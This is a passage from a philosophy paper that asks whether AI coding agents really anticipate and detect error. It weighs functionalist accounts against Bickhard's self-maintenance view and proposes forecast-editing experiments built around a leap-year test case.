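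Bickhard's own *Robots and Representations* may be the best text for the functionalist. In that paper, an indication is "falsified for the robot" if none of the indicated states occurs, and self-maintenance isn't mentioned. Bickhard had connected norms with systems far from equilibrium in earlier work, so he may just have left self-maintenance out. But the argument works without it. The error belongs to the robot because the robot can detect it and use it, and a functionalist can accept this without also requiring self-maintenance.

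She can also use the lion example to argue against requiring a stake. Two coding agents could forecast, compare and revise in exactly the same way, even if only one of them also kept itself in existence. The stake would make no difference to how either handled a forecast. Bickhard could answer that self-maintenance, unlike history, has effects now, since a system that stops maintaining itself disappears. But those effects concern whether the system lasts, not how it compares a result with an expectation.

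Bishop and Nasuto address this problem in their reply to Ryota Kanai, who bases consciousness on a system's intrinsic causal organisation. They argue that two systems could share that organisation and differ in whether anything is at stake for them. This position is reasonable as an account of consciousness but less convincing as an account of anticipation, because error detection already explains how an agent uses its forecasts. A stake seems necessary only for the further claim that being wrong is bad for the agent.

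### What experiments could decide

Researchers could use the leap-year case to test for detection. They would stop a run just before the test result arrives and have the agent rewrite its forecast, once to predict a pass and once to predict a failure. Both versions would have the same edit, command and remaining history, and would receive the same failure message. An agent that compares results with its forecasts should look for a mistake in its reasoning more often when it had predicted a pass, whereas one that only follows a rule about failed tests should react the same way in both versions. For unwritten forecasts, researchers would have to change the hidden states instead.

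Researchers could also test the limits of what the agent is prepared for by returning a pass with a warning, a failure with an unfamiliar error, or a failure in a different test. The results that make the agent abandon its plan would show which outcomes violate its expectations, which probabilities alone can't show.

ANTE lacks a control in which forecasts are scored against the results of other checks. That control would also test Dretske's account. If those forecasts came to guide the agent's actions just as strongly, what they indicate wouldn't explain their influence.

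No such experiment can show whether a system needs a stake to represent anything. Researchers can examine who powers, pays for and repairs an agent to find out whether it helps keep itself in existence. But a functionalist and a defender of the metabolic view could agree on all those facts and every experimental result and still disagree about whether the agent was wrong about the leap-year test.
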